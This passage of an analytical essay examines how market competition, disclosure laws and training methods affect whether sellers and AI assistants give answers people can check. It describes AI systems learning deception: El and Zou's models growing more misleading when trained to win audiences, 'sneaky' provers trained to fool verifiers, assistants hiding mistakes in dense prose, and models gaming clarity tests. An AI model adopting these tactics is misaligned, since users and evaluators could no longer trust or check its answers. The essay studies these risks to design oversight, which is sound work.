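Having a good alternative doesn't protect the customer either. Suppose she already has an account that she knows gives her 70% of the gain. The banks respond with the most uneven terms possible, giving customers all of the gain on half their services and none on the rest. If there are five banks, 97% of customers will find at least one bank that looks better than 70%, and they will leave for an account that gives them 50%. Competition still works normally on any feature that everybody checks, such as the main interest rate.

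In *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009), firms complicate their prices so that fewer customers learn the prices in the market. *A More General Model of Price Complexity* (Chioveanu, 2018) develops this idea with firms that choose a price and whether to state it simply or in a complicated way. Experts buy from the cheapest firm, and confused customers pick a firm at random. Each complicated price increases the number of confused customers.

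A bank whose price is in the middle of the range gains nothing by confusing customers if it has one rival, because it wins half the experts and half the confused customers. If it has nine rivals, it wins an expert only when all nine charge more, which happens about 0.2% of the time, but it still wins a tenth of the confused customers, so it does much better when customers are confused. In the simplest version of the model, where each complicated price adds the same amount of confusion, firms state their prices simply 50% of the time when there are two firms, 37% when there are four and 23% when there are ten.

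As the number of firms grows, nearly all of them complicate their prices, but Chioveanu finds that customers don't always suffer. Firms in a crowded market make the highest possible profits if people get used to jargon, so that each additional complicated price confuses fewer of them than the last. But if people get demoralized and each one confuses more of them than the last, profits fall towards zero, because a firm that simplifies its price turns many confused customers into experts, whom it can win with a low price.

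### Two sellers or four

Adding sellers in a laboratory experiment led to more mistakes but much lower prices. *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (Beckett, 2024) reports the experiment, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, ran with 192 people. Sellers offered identical objects that cost them 100 tokens each and were worth 800 to buyers. In some markets sellers had to state a single price, while in others they could split it into as many as 16 parts, which buyers had to add up.

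| | Two sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Average price paid, single prices | 206 | 126 |
| Average price paid, up to 16 parts | 348 | 165 |
| Mistaken purchases, single prices | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| Mistaken purchases, up to 16 parts | 14.4% | 27.8% |

Some increase in mistakes is expected with more sellers, because a buyer choosing at random would miss the cheapest offer half the time with two sellers and three quarters of the time with four. Splitting the price cost buyers an extra 143 tokens with two sellers and 38 with four, though that difference could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with ten sellers, or with sellers who could invent new kinds of complexity.

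Beckett also used data from a related experiment to estimate a seller's best reply to a single rival. When the rival's price was low, the most profitable reply could be to charge more and make the price as complicated as possible. Competition can therefore push prices down while giving a seller a reason to confuse people.

### Why a second adviser can mean simpler advice

Asriyan and colleagues reach a more encouraging result when they let the customer look for another adviser after refusing an account. She then loses less by refusing, so advisers have to offer better accounts.

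The size of the effect can be calculated for the earlier market where a good account saves the customer $100, a bad one costs her $100, and advisers earn 30% as much from good accounts as from bad ones. If she can't find another adviser, she keeps her current account.

| Chance of finding another adviser | Accounts that are good | Accounts that advisers complicate | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
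| 0% | 56% | 44% | $32 |
| 50% | 69% | 31% | $56 |
| 90% | 93% | 7% | $92 |

Advisers in this market simplify good accounts and complicate bad ones, so complexity falls because there are fewer bad accounts to hide.

The results differ from Carlin's because obfuscation affects comparison differently. In Carlin's model, one bank's complicated price makes the whole market harder to compare, which weakens its rivals. An adviser's complicated description makes only his own account harder to understand, and the customer can still read the next adviser's description just as easily. Spiegler's banks take advantage of customers who draw large conclusions from one fee, rather than making comparison harder as such, whereas the adviser's customer knows how reliable her impression is.

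### When a second answer takes seconds

The market for assistants has features of both kinds of market. A user can put her question to a rival assistant in seconds. But Asriyan and colleagues assume that customers can read each description without time or effort. If a user needs an hour to judge an answer, a second answer is worth much less to her, and obfuscation could protect an assistant from comparison, as it protects firms that make their prices slow to learn in Ellison and Wolitzky's model.

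Training on approval of single answers wouldn't directly reward an assistant for discouraging users from asking a rival, because a thumbs-up doesn't depend on whether they do. A reward for keeping users in the app would come closer. The adviser model better fits an assistant that seeks only approval of its current answer, once the model includes the effort users spend judging that answer.

A user can also compare two answers without judging either in full. Suppose two assistants each pick the right one of two bank accounts 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree 68% of the time, and when they agree, they will be right 94% of the time. If they share some mistakes, so that both are wrong 12% of the time, they will be right only 86% of the time when they agree. This check works only if both assistants commit to an answer, because one that says the choice "depends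 on your priorities" doesn't give the user a pick to compare.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition can serve a user well even when every assistant is biased. In one example, a doctor consults several medical assistants, each of which favours the drugs of the company that sponsors it. Each drug has only one maker, so averaging the assistants' preferences cancels out the biases and leaves the patient's interest. If the user's interests are close to some weighted mix of the providers' interests, and she tries every assistant before choosing the best, in equilibrium she does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly loyal assistant.

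The proof assumes that the user can work out how well each assistant would serve her, which obfuscation makes difficult. The providers' biases also have to differ. If every provider gains from answers that people approve without checking, mixing their interests doesn't remove that bias.

### Whether careful users protect everyone else

Even if most people never compare answers, those who do might keep assistants honest for everyone. *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) surveys models of when careful buyers protect other buyers and when they benefit at the others' expense.

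If a bank has to charge everyone the same fee, customers who compare fees before choosing protect those who don't. In one of Armstrong's models, when nobody compares, the fee is 50% of the most that anyone would pay for the service. It falls to 33% if half the customers compare and to 9% if nine in ten do.

The effect reverses if careful customers can avoid the fee altogether, like Hilton's wary guests. Suppose an account costs the bank $10 a month to run and careless customers pay $20 a month in avoidable charges. If half the customers are careful, competition pushes the monthly price to zero, so careful customers pay nothing and careless ones pay $20. If 90% are careful, there are fewer careless customers to subsidize them, and the monthly price rises to $8. Careless customers then pay $28, so they are worse off when more customers are careful.

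More competition can also widen the gap between the prices that careful buyers and other buyers pay. In a market where half the buyers compare every price and the rest pick a seller at random, Armstrong's formula implies that going from two sellers to four lowers the average price careful buyers pay from 0.45 to 0.35 of what the product is worth to them. The average price the others pay rises from 0.55 to 0.65, because each seller has less chance of winning the careful buyers and concentrates on the rest.

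If sellers can offer each group a different contract, neither group affects the other. This may be the most worrying case for assistants. When an assistant answers everyone in the same style, a careful user's rejection of a dense answer helps make later answers clearer for all users. If the assistant wrote clearly only for users who check its answers, the others would lose that benefit.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the work of Collina and colleagues to many users. It finds that competition can serve a varied population under weaker conditions when providers can personalize their models than when everyone gets the same model. Personalization helps users who can tell how well an assistant serves them, but other users may lose the protection they get from sharing a model with these more careful users.

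### Models trained to win customers

Competition can also change a model directly if its developer trains it on winning outputs. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, this way in simulated sales, elections and social media. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Another language model, simulating an audience of 20 different people, chose between the messages and gave reasons for each choice. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner and, in one version, to predict the audience's comments.

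The table shows how that version did against the same model before training, and how often another language model found false or misleading claims in its messages.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
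| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Their summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from versions of Llama trained in different ways. The version with the 14.0% rise had a sales gain of 5.9 points and produced about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

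Still, training increased harmful behaviour fairly consistently. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and training made the harm more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more contests while spreading less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but almost no more successful, so falsehoods did not always explain the wins. In a test with real people, 56% of 925 choices favoured the trained Llama's product descriptions over the untrained model's, so at least some of the persuasiveness gained in simulation carried over to people.

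El and Zou mainly found falsehood rather than obfuscation, as Liang and colleagues did with their shopping assistant. In one example, the model trained with the audience's comments invented a silicone case for a watch, a claim that a buyer could refute by reading the product details. The version trained only on winning messages wrote "high-quality materials", which is vaguer and harder to refute. El and Zou didn't measure how long anyone needed to check a claim.

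The simulation also left out much of what disciplines real sellers. The audience judged only the messages, and nobody bought the case, learned what it was made of and then switched to another seller. The number of competitors also stayed fixed. The experiment shows what can happen when the reward is for winning over an audience that never learns the outcome.

### Shopping helpers and paid recommendations

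An AI shopping assistant could compare offers for the buyer. Price search engines only made offers easier to find, but an assistant could also make them easier to understand. It can read forty pages of fees for each of ten banks. In Beckett's markets, it could add up sixteen prices at once, so sellers would gain nothing by splitting their prices.

But the buyer then has to judge the helper's recommendation, and the helper may have interests of its own. Armstrong describes a model in which a salesman steers customers who don't compare prices towards whichever seller pays him the most. Sellers with higher prices offer higher commissions, so these customers end up with the most expensive product. Careful customers ignore the salesman and buy the cheapest.

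Sellers already help pay for some of these tools. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, a January 2026 Schneier on Security essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, reports that the AI search company Perplexity began testing ads in 2024 and Microsoft added them to Copilot a few months later. Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, also carried ads. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon test ads in the free version of ChatGPT.

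Schneier and Sanders worry that an assistant might recommend an airline because the assistant's provider gets paid for every mention. They cite a review of 121 randomized trials which found that AI models were as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. This shows that paid recommendations could work, but not that assistants are making them. Some ChatGPT users believed they had seen paid placements in its answers, but their essay includes no measurements of whether advertising changed what an assistant recommended or made its answers harder to check.

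A provider paid for labelled advertisements beside its answers has a reason to keep people reading, while one paid a commission on sales has a stake in the recommendation itself, like an adviser who earns more from bad accounts. The advisers with the worst accounts also had the simplest paperwork, so clear writing from an assistant funded by commissions doesn't show that its recommendations are sound. A better test would be to ask the assistant the same questions with and without a sponsor and compare its recommendations.

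### When rivals gain by being clear

Competition rewards clarity most reliably when checking is easy. *Obfuscation and Rational Inattention* (Janssen and Kasinger, 2022) models two firms whose customers decide how much effort to put into understanding prices. The firms can end up with high, obscure prices or low, transparent ones. The obscure outcome disappears if getting information takes little enough effort, or if one firm looks much more attractive to begin with.

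Gaudeul and Sugden (2009) argue in *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods* that customers also push firms away from needless complexity when they consider only the offers they can easily compare. Refusing to buy what they don't understand seems to be a weaker defence. Buyers do this in *Curbing Obfuscation* (Gu and Wenzel, 2020), yet firms still complicate their products, and the more transparent firms charge higher prices on average. A user who follows Gaudeul and Sugden's rule might ask several assistants for the yearly cost of each account and ignore any assistant that won't give a number.

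When answers are hard to check, users need a visible track record for each assistant, which one person can rarely build alone. Suppose one assistant is right 90% of the time and another 80%. If a user checks ten answers from each, the better assistant will come out ahead only 62% of the time, and at an hour per answer the checking will take 20 hours. With a hundred answers from each, the better assistant will come out ahead about 97% of the time. Users could pool their results, or a testing organization could do the checking, but the record has to count correct answers, because a ranking based on votes mostly reflects approval, even after an adjustment for style.

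Users also have to be able to act on what they learn. An assistant that has stored years of someone's preferences and documents is harder to leave than one that keeps nothing, which makes refusing its answers less useful. Programmers can look up which past edits caused trouble and try another model on the same code. The bank customer, however, sees the result of only one recommendation and may never learn what the other account would have cost her. Competition is therefore more likely to make coding assistants clear than financial advice.

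## Which disclosure rules and training choices make clear answers pay?

A bank customer can't reward the clearer adviser if she never learns what the other account would have cost her. Lawmakers try to help by making sellers disclose more, and AI developers can help by changing what they reward in training. Either approach can fail if the requirement is loose, because a seller or a model may meet it and still be just as hard to check.

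### When sellers choose the wording

A bank can meet a duty to disclose its fees by handing over forty pages. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the senders who split one number into twenty also disclosed everything they had to. If a rule doesn't specify the form of disclosure, readers can in principle find out the truth, but the seller decides how much effort it takes.

Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, tested a rule about wording instead. In their laboratory game, a sender sees a secret number from 0 to 5 and wants the receiver to guess high, while the receiver wants to guess accurately. In one version, the sender can stay silent or send any range that contains the number, such as "2 to 5". In the other, she must either send the exact number or stay silent.

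The sender's best vague message runs from the true number up to 5. A wary receiver who sees "2 to 5" guesses 2, for the same reason that Grossman's customers assume a box labelled "at least six" holds six apples. A naive receiver guesses the middle of the range, 3.5. If the sender stays silent, the naive receiver guesses 2.5, the average of all the numbers.

The table shows how far off the model predicts each kind of receiver will be if a ban on vagueness leads senders with a 0 or a 1 to stay silent.

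| Secret number | Naive receiver, vagueness allowed | Naive receiver, vagueness banned | Wary receiver, vagueness allowed | Wary receiver, vagueness banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ban helps naive receivers when the number is mid-range, because senders now reveal those numbers exactly. It slightly hurts wary receivers, who could decode a vague message perfectly but can't tell whether a silent sender has a 0 or a 1.

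The 158 participants behaved much like this. Senders disclosed something in 75% of rounds when they could be vague and in 51.5% when they couldn't. Banning vague messages reduced naive receivers' average mistake by about 0.25. Wary receivers' average mistake rose by 0.14, and the average across all receivers fell by 0.06, but both changes could be due to chance. The overall improvement grew to 0.16 and became statistically significant when Deversi and colleagues excluded the 30% of rounds in which senders had acted against their own interests. They chose this exclusion after seeing the data, though they reasonably argue that firms act against their own interests less often than students in a laboratory.

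Firms can still hide bad news by staying silent, so Deversi and colleagues recommend that lawmakers who can make disclosure compulsory also require precise language. Where compulsory disclosure is impractical, perhaps because a regulator can't tell whether a firm has the information, a ban on vague claims can still help. For example, Germany's main product tester, Stiftung Warentest, lets manufacturers advertise a "very good" rating only if they also give the exact mark.

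Another option is a standard form, where an empty box shows that something is missing. *Hiding a Flaw* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) offers some indirect evidence on whether this helps. Senders in the study had either one number from 1 to 5 or two separate numbers, and could reveal or withhold each. Those with two numbers revealed the low ones, 1 and 2, in 33.4% of cases, compared with 16.5% for those with one. Senders expected receivers to be suspicious if they saw one number but not the other. But receivers became no more suspicious, and kept guessing that a hidden number was close to 3, the average. A bank might therefore fill in a box on a fee form to avoid suspicion, but customers may not infer much if the box stays empty.

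### All-in prices

Rules on hidden fees now require sellers to state a specific number, the total price. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees*, which took effect in May 2025, covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging such as hotels. Sellers must include all mandatory fees except taxes and shipping in any advertised price, and display the total more prominently than its parts. They must also use plain language and avoid vague names such as "convenience fee".

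StubHub, which began showing fees late after its 2015 experiment, agreed in April 2026 to pay $10 million over prices it displayed in the first days after the rule took effect. According to the FTC, StubHub's first two price displays often left out mandatory fees, and the third listed the fees without a total. Customers still had to do the arithmetic, as buyers did in Beckett's experiment when sellers split a price into sixteen parts.

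British law is broader. The CMA's *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), guidance from the UK's competition and consumer regulator, applies to anyone who sells or promotes products to consumers. The first price a customer sees must include taxes and all other unavoidable charges. Sellers may list the parts without a total only if they can't reasonably calculate the total in advance. In April 2026 the CMA issued its first fine under its new powers. It fined the AA, a motoring company, £4.2 million because its driving schools had left a mandatory £3 booking fee out of their initial prices. The AA must also refund more than £760,000 to over 80,000 learner drivers.

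The United States may loosen its rules on displaying airfares. Since 2011, airlines have had to display the total fare more prominently than its components. *Trump Administration Moves to Repeal Obama's Airfare Transparency Rule* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that at the end of June 2026, the Department of Transportation proposed requiring only that the total be as prominent as its components. The components alone can be very misleading. *It could soon be harder to see the full price* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026) describes a flight from Los Angeles to London with a base fare of $21 and another $328 in taxes and fees, including a $290 charge by the airline.

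All-in prices work less well when the cost depends on the customer's behaviour. The American rule lets sellers leave out charges they can't know at the time of purchase, such as late fees. A similar rule for banks would probably leave overdraft charges out of the headline price, since the bank doesn't know how often a new customer will overdraw.

Using the fact that the customer overdraws twice a month, an assistant could calculate her total yearly cost, $144 for Account A and $840 for Account B. If a developer rewarded answers for stating this figure and the charges it includes, the buried answer would lose its main advantage. The assistant could still get the figure wrong, but the customer could check it more easily than a claim of "stronger overall value for most customer profiles".

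Requiring precision can also do harm, because vague wording is sometimes honest. Deversi and colleagues note that an organization may be vague because it is uncertain, and forcing it to give an exact figure would make readers too confident. If the customer's overdrafts vary from month to month, a range of $700 to $1,000 would be better than $840.

### Why the first price has to bind

Showing a price early helps only if the seller has to honour it. *Nested Search* (Zhang, 2026) models buyers who inspect a product in two stages, each of which takes effort, such as scanning a list of mugs online and then opening the page for one of them. If the seller can raise the price at the second stage, buyers ignore the first price. The seller also knows that anyone who opens the page already liked what she saw, so he can charge her more.

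In a simple example of the model, the market has very many sellers and no production costs. Each of the two stages reveals a part of the product's value that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and inspecting them costs the buyer 0.05 and 0.10, respectively. Zhang's formulas give a price of about 0.65 if sellers can raise it later and 0.31 if they can't. A ban on later increases raises the buyer's average gain, after search costs, from about 0.49 to 0.83.

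Buyers in this model correctly foresee the higher price, but no seller can credibly promise a lower one until the law makes the promise binding. Zhang proves the result only for markets with very many sellers.

Controlling prices still leaves sellers some choice over what else they reveal. *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets* (Boleslavsky and Krasteva, 2026) models firms that have no prices and only want customers to choose them, which makes them more like assistants seeking approval. Each firm decides how much a visitor learns about how well its product suits her, for example by editing a film trailer. Some customers find visits effortless and visit every firm, while casual customers find each visit tiresome.

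Suppose a casual customer stops searching once she finds a film she expects to rate at least 0.6 out of 1. If the trailer shows her that she would rate a film 0.5, she moves on. But if the studio makes trailers that look the same whether she would rate the film 0.5 or 0.8, and both are equally likely, she expects 0.65 and stops searching. This hurts the studio with customers who compare every film, because they now expect only 0.65 from a film they would rate 0.8.

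When there are many firms, a casual customer who leaves will probably never return, so firms conceal all values below her stopping point. Boleslavsky and Krasteva find that even unlimited competition doesn't lead to full disclosure, and that casual customers can be worse off with more firms. But firms do approach full disclosure as the cost of visiting them falls towards zero. The comparable change for an assistant would be to make its answers nearly effortless to check, which several training methods attempt.

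### Rewarding answers that a weaker checker can verify

Whether an assistant gains from dense writing depends on how many wrong answers evaluators approve, how many correct answers they reject, how tiresome they find the reading, and how much they trust the assistant beforehand. Training can change all four. Prover-verifier games, a family of training methods, target the first two.

Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). A powerful model, the prover, tries to persuade a weaker model, the verifier, of a particular answer, whether or not it is true. The verifier tries to choose the correct answer. It learns to ignore messages that could support a false answer, so the prover can persuade it only with evidence the verifier can check. On two small algorithmic tasks, the verifier remained reliable even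 when the researchers stopped training it and optimized messages to convince it.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, adapted the idea to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. They repeated three steps:

1. Train a small verifier to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Train a larger model in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
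3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and people who had little time to check each solution also became more accurate at judging the helpful ones. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky ones, since the method also trains a skilled deceiver. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to judge.

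The model that learned to write checkable solutions gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained purely for correctness. Whether that loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how much better readers get at catching mistakes. Suppose the more accurate model gets 80 of 100 questions right and readers miss half of its 20 mistakes. If the clearer model gets 70 right, it misleads readers less often only if they miss fewer than a third of its 30 mistakes. A developer might avoid some of the loss by training one model to find the answer and another to explain it, though the second would have to preserve the first one's reasoning.

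This kind of training also needs questions with known answers, since someone has to tell the verifier which solutions were right. For the bank customer's question, a developer could invent customers whose yearly costs a program can calculate. This would be much harder for advice about a career or a lawsuit.

Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* extends the approach to conversations in which the verifier can question the prover. Such questions should lead people to reject fewer good answers and accept fewer bad ones.

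### Critics, debates and flaws that nobody can find

A developer can give evaluators a critic, a model that points out possible mistakes, instead of making answers easier to check. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics for code. These critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

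Critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead people to reject good answers. Human reviewers working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

A critic can make dense writing more or less rewarding. In the earlier invented example, evaluators approved 30% of wrong plain answers and 60% of wrong dense ones, and dense writing earned more reward whenever fewer than 71% of answers were correct. If a critic exposes half of the mistakes that people miss in either style, the approval rates fall to 15% and 30%, and that threshold drops to 50%. If the critic is much better with plain answers, the rates might instead fall to 10% and 50%. Evaluators then miss fewer mistakes overall than they did without a critic, but the threshold rises to 78% because the gap between the two rates has grown from 30 to 40 percentage points. Developers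 therefore need critics that work on answers people find hard to follow.

In debate, two models argue against each other in front of a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested a version in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges who couldn't read a story answered questions about it correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine, so judges could spot invented quotations like those that persuaded judges in the reading task by Wen and colleagues.

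Debate can fail if nobody can locate a flaw, a problem that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 as "obfuscated arguments." Suppose a debater presents a 100-step argument with one wrong step, and neither debater knows which step it is. A judge who can check only one step has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument of the same length. The judge can't tell these cases apart, so she will accept some false conclusions if she trusts such arguments and reject some true ones if she doesn't.

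Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, judges how likely each is to be true without having to find the mistake. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If the prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, it has little to gain from a challenge.

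"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computing effort as its opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. A chain of 100 steps can easily break this condition. If errors are independent and each step is 99% likely to be right, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being right, compared with 90% if each step is 99.9% likely to be right. An honest prover therefore has to find a less fragile argument, and some true claims may not have one. The theorem is about an idealized debate, so it doesn't show how well real models would follow the procedure.

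### More time, later ratings and admitted doubt

Simpler changes can also help evaluators. Giving them more time should reduce missed errors, especially in dense answers, and may also keep them from rejecting some good answers as confusing. A developer can pay annotators for the extra time but can't make users spend it. Sources reduce missed errors only if someone opens them, and most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never did. A developer could have annotators mark the sentence in the source that supports each claim, or have a program check that such a sentence exists.

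Evaluators who rate an answer later have information they couldn't get from reading it, however carefully. The bank customer, for example, could rate the recommendation after her first month's charges arrive. *RLHS* (2025), by some of the researchers who later built the shopping assistant, tested a version of this in which evaluators saw an answer's consequences, simulated by a language model, before rating it. Assistants trained on these ratings served users' goals better than assistants trained on immediate ones. Real outcomes are harder to use because they arrive slowly and depend on many things besides the answer.

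A developer can also reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests encourage guessing because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". They suggest stating a confidence threshold and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. For a threshold of 75%, a correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −3, so guessing would raise the expected score only if the model is more than 75% sure.

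It matters a lot who decides that an answer is wrong. The table uses the same invented approval rates as before, with admissions approved half the time, and adds a penalty equal to one approval. It shows what would earn a model the most reward, depending on how likely its answer is to be right.

| Penalty | Admit ignorance | Answer densely | Answer plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Below 71% | Above 71% |
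| For each answer that evaluators reject | Below 58% | 58% to 79% | Above 79% |
| For each answer that is actually wrong | Below 73% | Never | Above 73% |

Penalizing rejected answers makes the model more willing to admit ignorance, but it also makes hiding a mistake more valuable. For example, without a penalty the model would plainly write an answer that has a 75% chance of being right, but with the penalty a dense version scores higher. Penalizing wrong answers instead of rejected ones avoids this problem, because dense writing can't hide a mistake when answers are checked against later outcomes or an answer key. Pang and colleagues' heavier penalties for mistakes that people found hard to judge work the same way, because they relied on reference answers.

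### What developers and lawmakers ask for

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes close to prohibiting the buried bank answer. It asks Claude to convey as much confidence as it has and not to create false impressions, even through true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. It also counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people as a failure of honesty.

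OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its 2025 versions ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, and dropped much of its detailed style guidance. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies the change by arguing that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

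These principles mostly concern what a model is trying to do. But a model could follow an honesty rule as far as it can tell and still write in a style that became common because evaluators missed mistakes in answers written that way. Training a model to follow the principles would help only if the developer also measured what readers understood.

Transparency law for AI mainly requires labels. Under the European Union's AI Act, people must be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and developers must mark AI-generated content. The notice that a system is AI must be clear, but the rule doesn't require the same of the system's answers. The Act has further requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess whether someone should get a loan. Businesses that use these systems must be able to interpret their output, and people affected by some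 decisions can ask for an explanation. General advice about checking accounts isn't on the high-risk list. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but not to make individual answers checkable.

A warning label can change only how much people trust an answer before they read it. In the model by Asriyan and colleagues, if a warning lowered customers' trust from 80% to 50%, advisers with good accounts would start describing them simply, but advisers with bad accounts would still complicate theirs. Lower trust also leads people to reject more good answers, so a label is a poor substitute for an answer they can check.

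Consumer law may be stricter when an assistant helps to sell something. The CMA holds price comparison sites and online marketplaces responsible for the prices they show, even when another company makes the sale. The same reasoning could apply to a shopping assistant, whose provider would then have to show a product's full price. The assistant's explanation of why the customer should buy the product could remain hard to check.

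### Can a model fake clarity?

If a developer rewards clarity, a model may learn to write answers that only look clear. "Account B is cheaper because it has no monthly fee" would do very well on the Fog index but leaves out the $70 in overdraft charges. A language model grading clarity might give higher scores for headings, a confident tone or a list of sources. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed the most errors in assertive answers, so a reward for sounding clear could make mistakes harder to catch.

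A better test is whether readers judge an answer correctly. A developer could take a correct answer, plant a mistake in a copy, and give each version to different readers for the same short time. The score would be the share of readers who reject the flawed version minus the share who reject the correct one. If readers of one style reject 70% of flawed answers and 10% of correct ones, that style scores 60 points. A style that makes readers suspicious of every answer might lead them to reject 75% of flawed answers and 40% of correct ones, for a score of 35. Headings and a confident tone would raise the score only if they helped readers tell the two versions apart.

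A model could still learn to game this test. It might make arithmetic easy to check, because the planted mistakes are usually arithmetical, while continuing to hide omissions. Varying the planted mistakes would make this harder. The model might also leave out an important warning that readers find hard to judge, which counting omissions as mistakes would discourage. The sneaky role in Kirchner and colleagues' method serves a similar purpose by continually producing new ways to fool the checker.

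Testing every answer on people during training is too slow and expensive, so developers will usually need a model that predicts what readers would catch. They can check whether its predictions still hold by testing people on fresh questions for each new version of the assistant. If they keep those results out of the reward, the tests will show whether the assistant has learned to exploit the model's errors.
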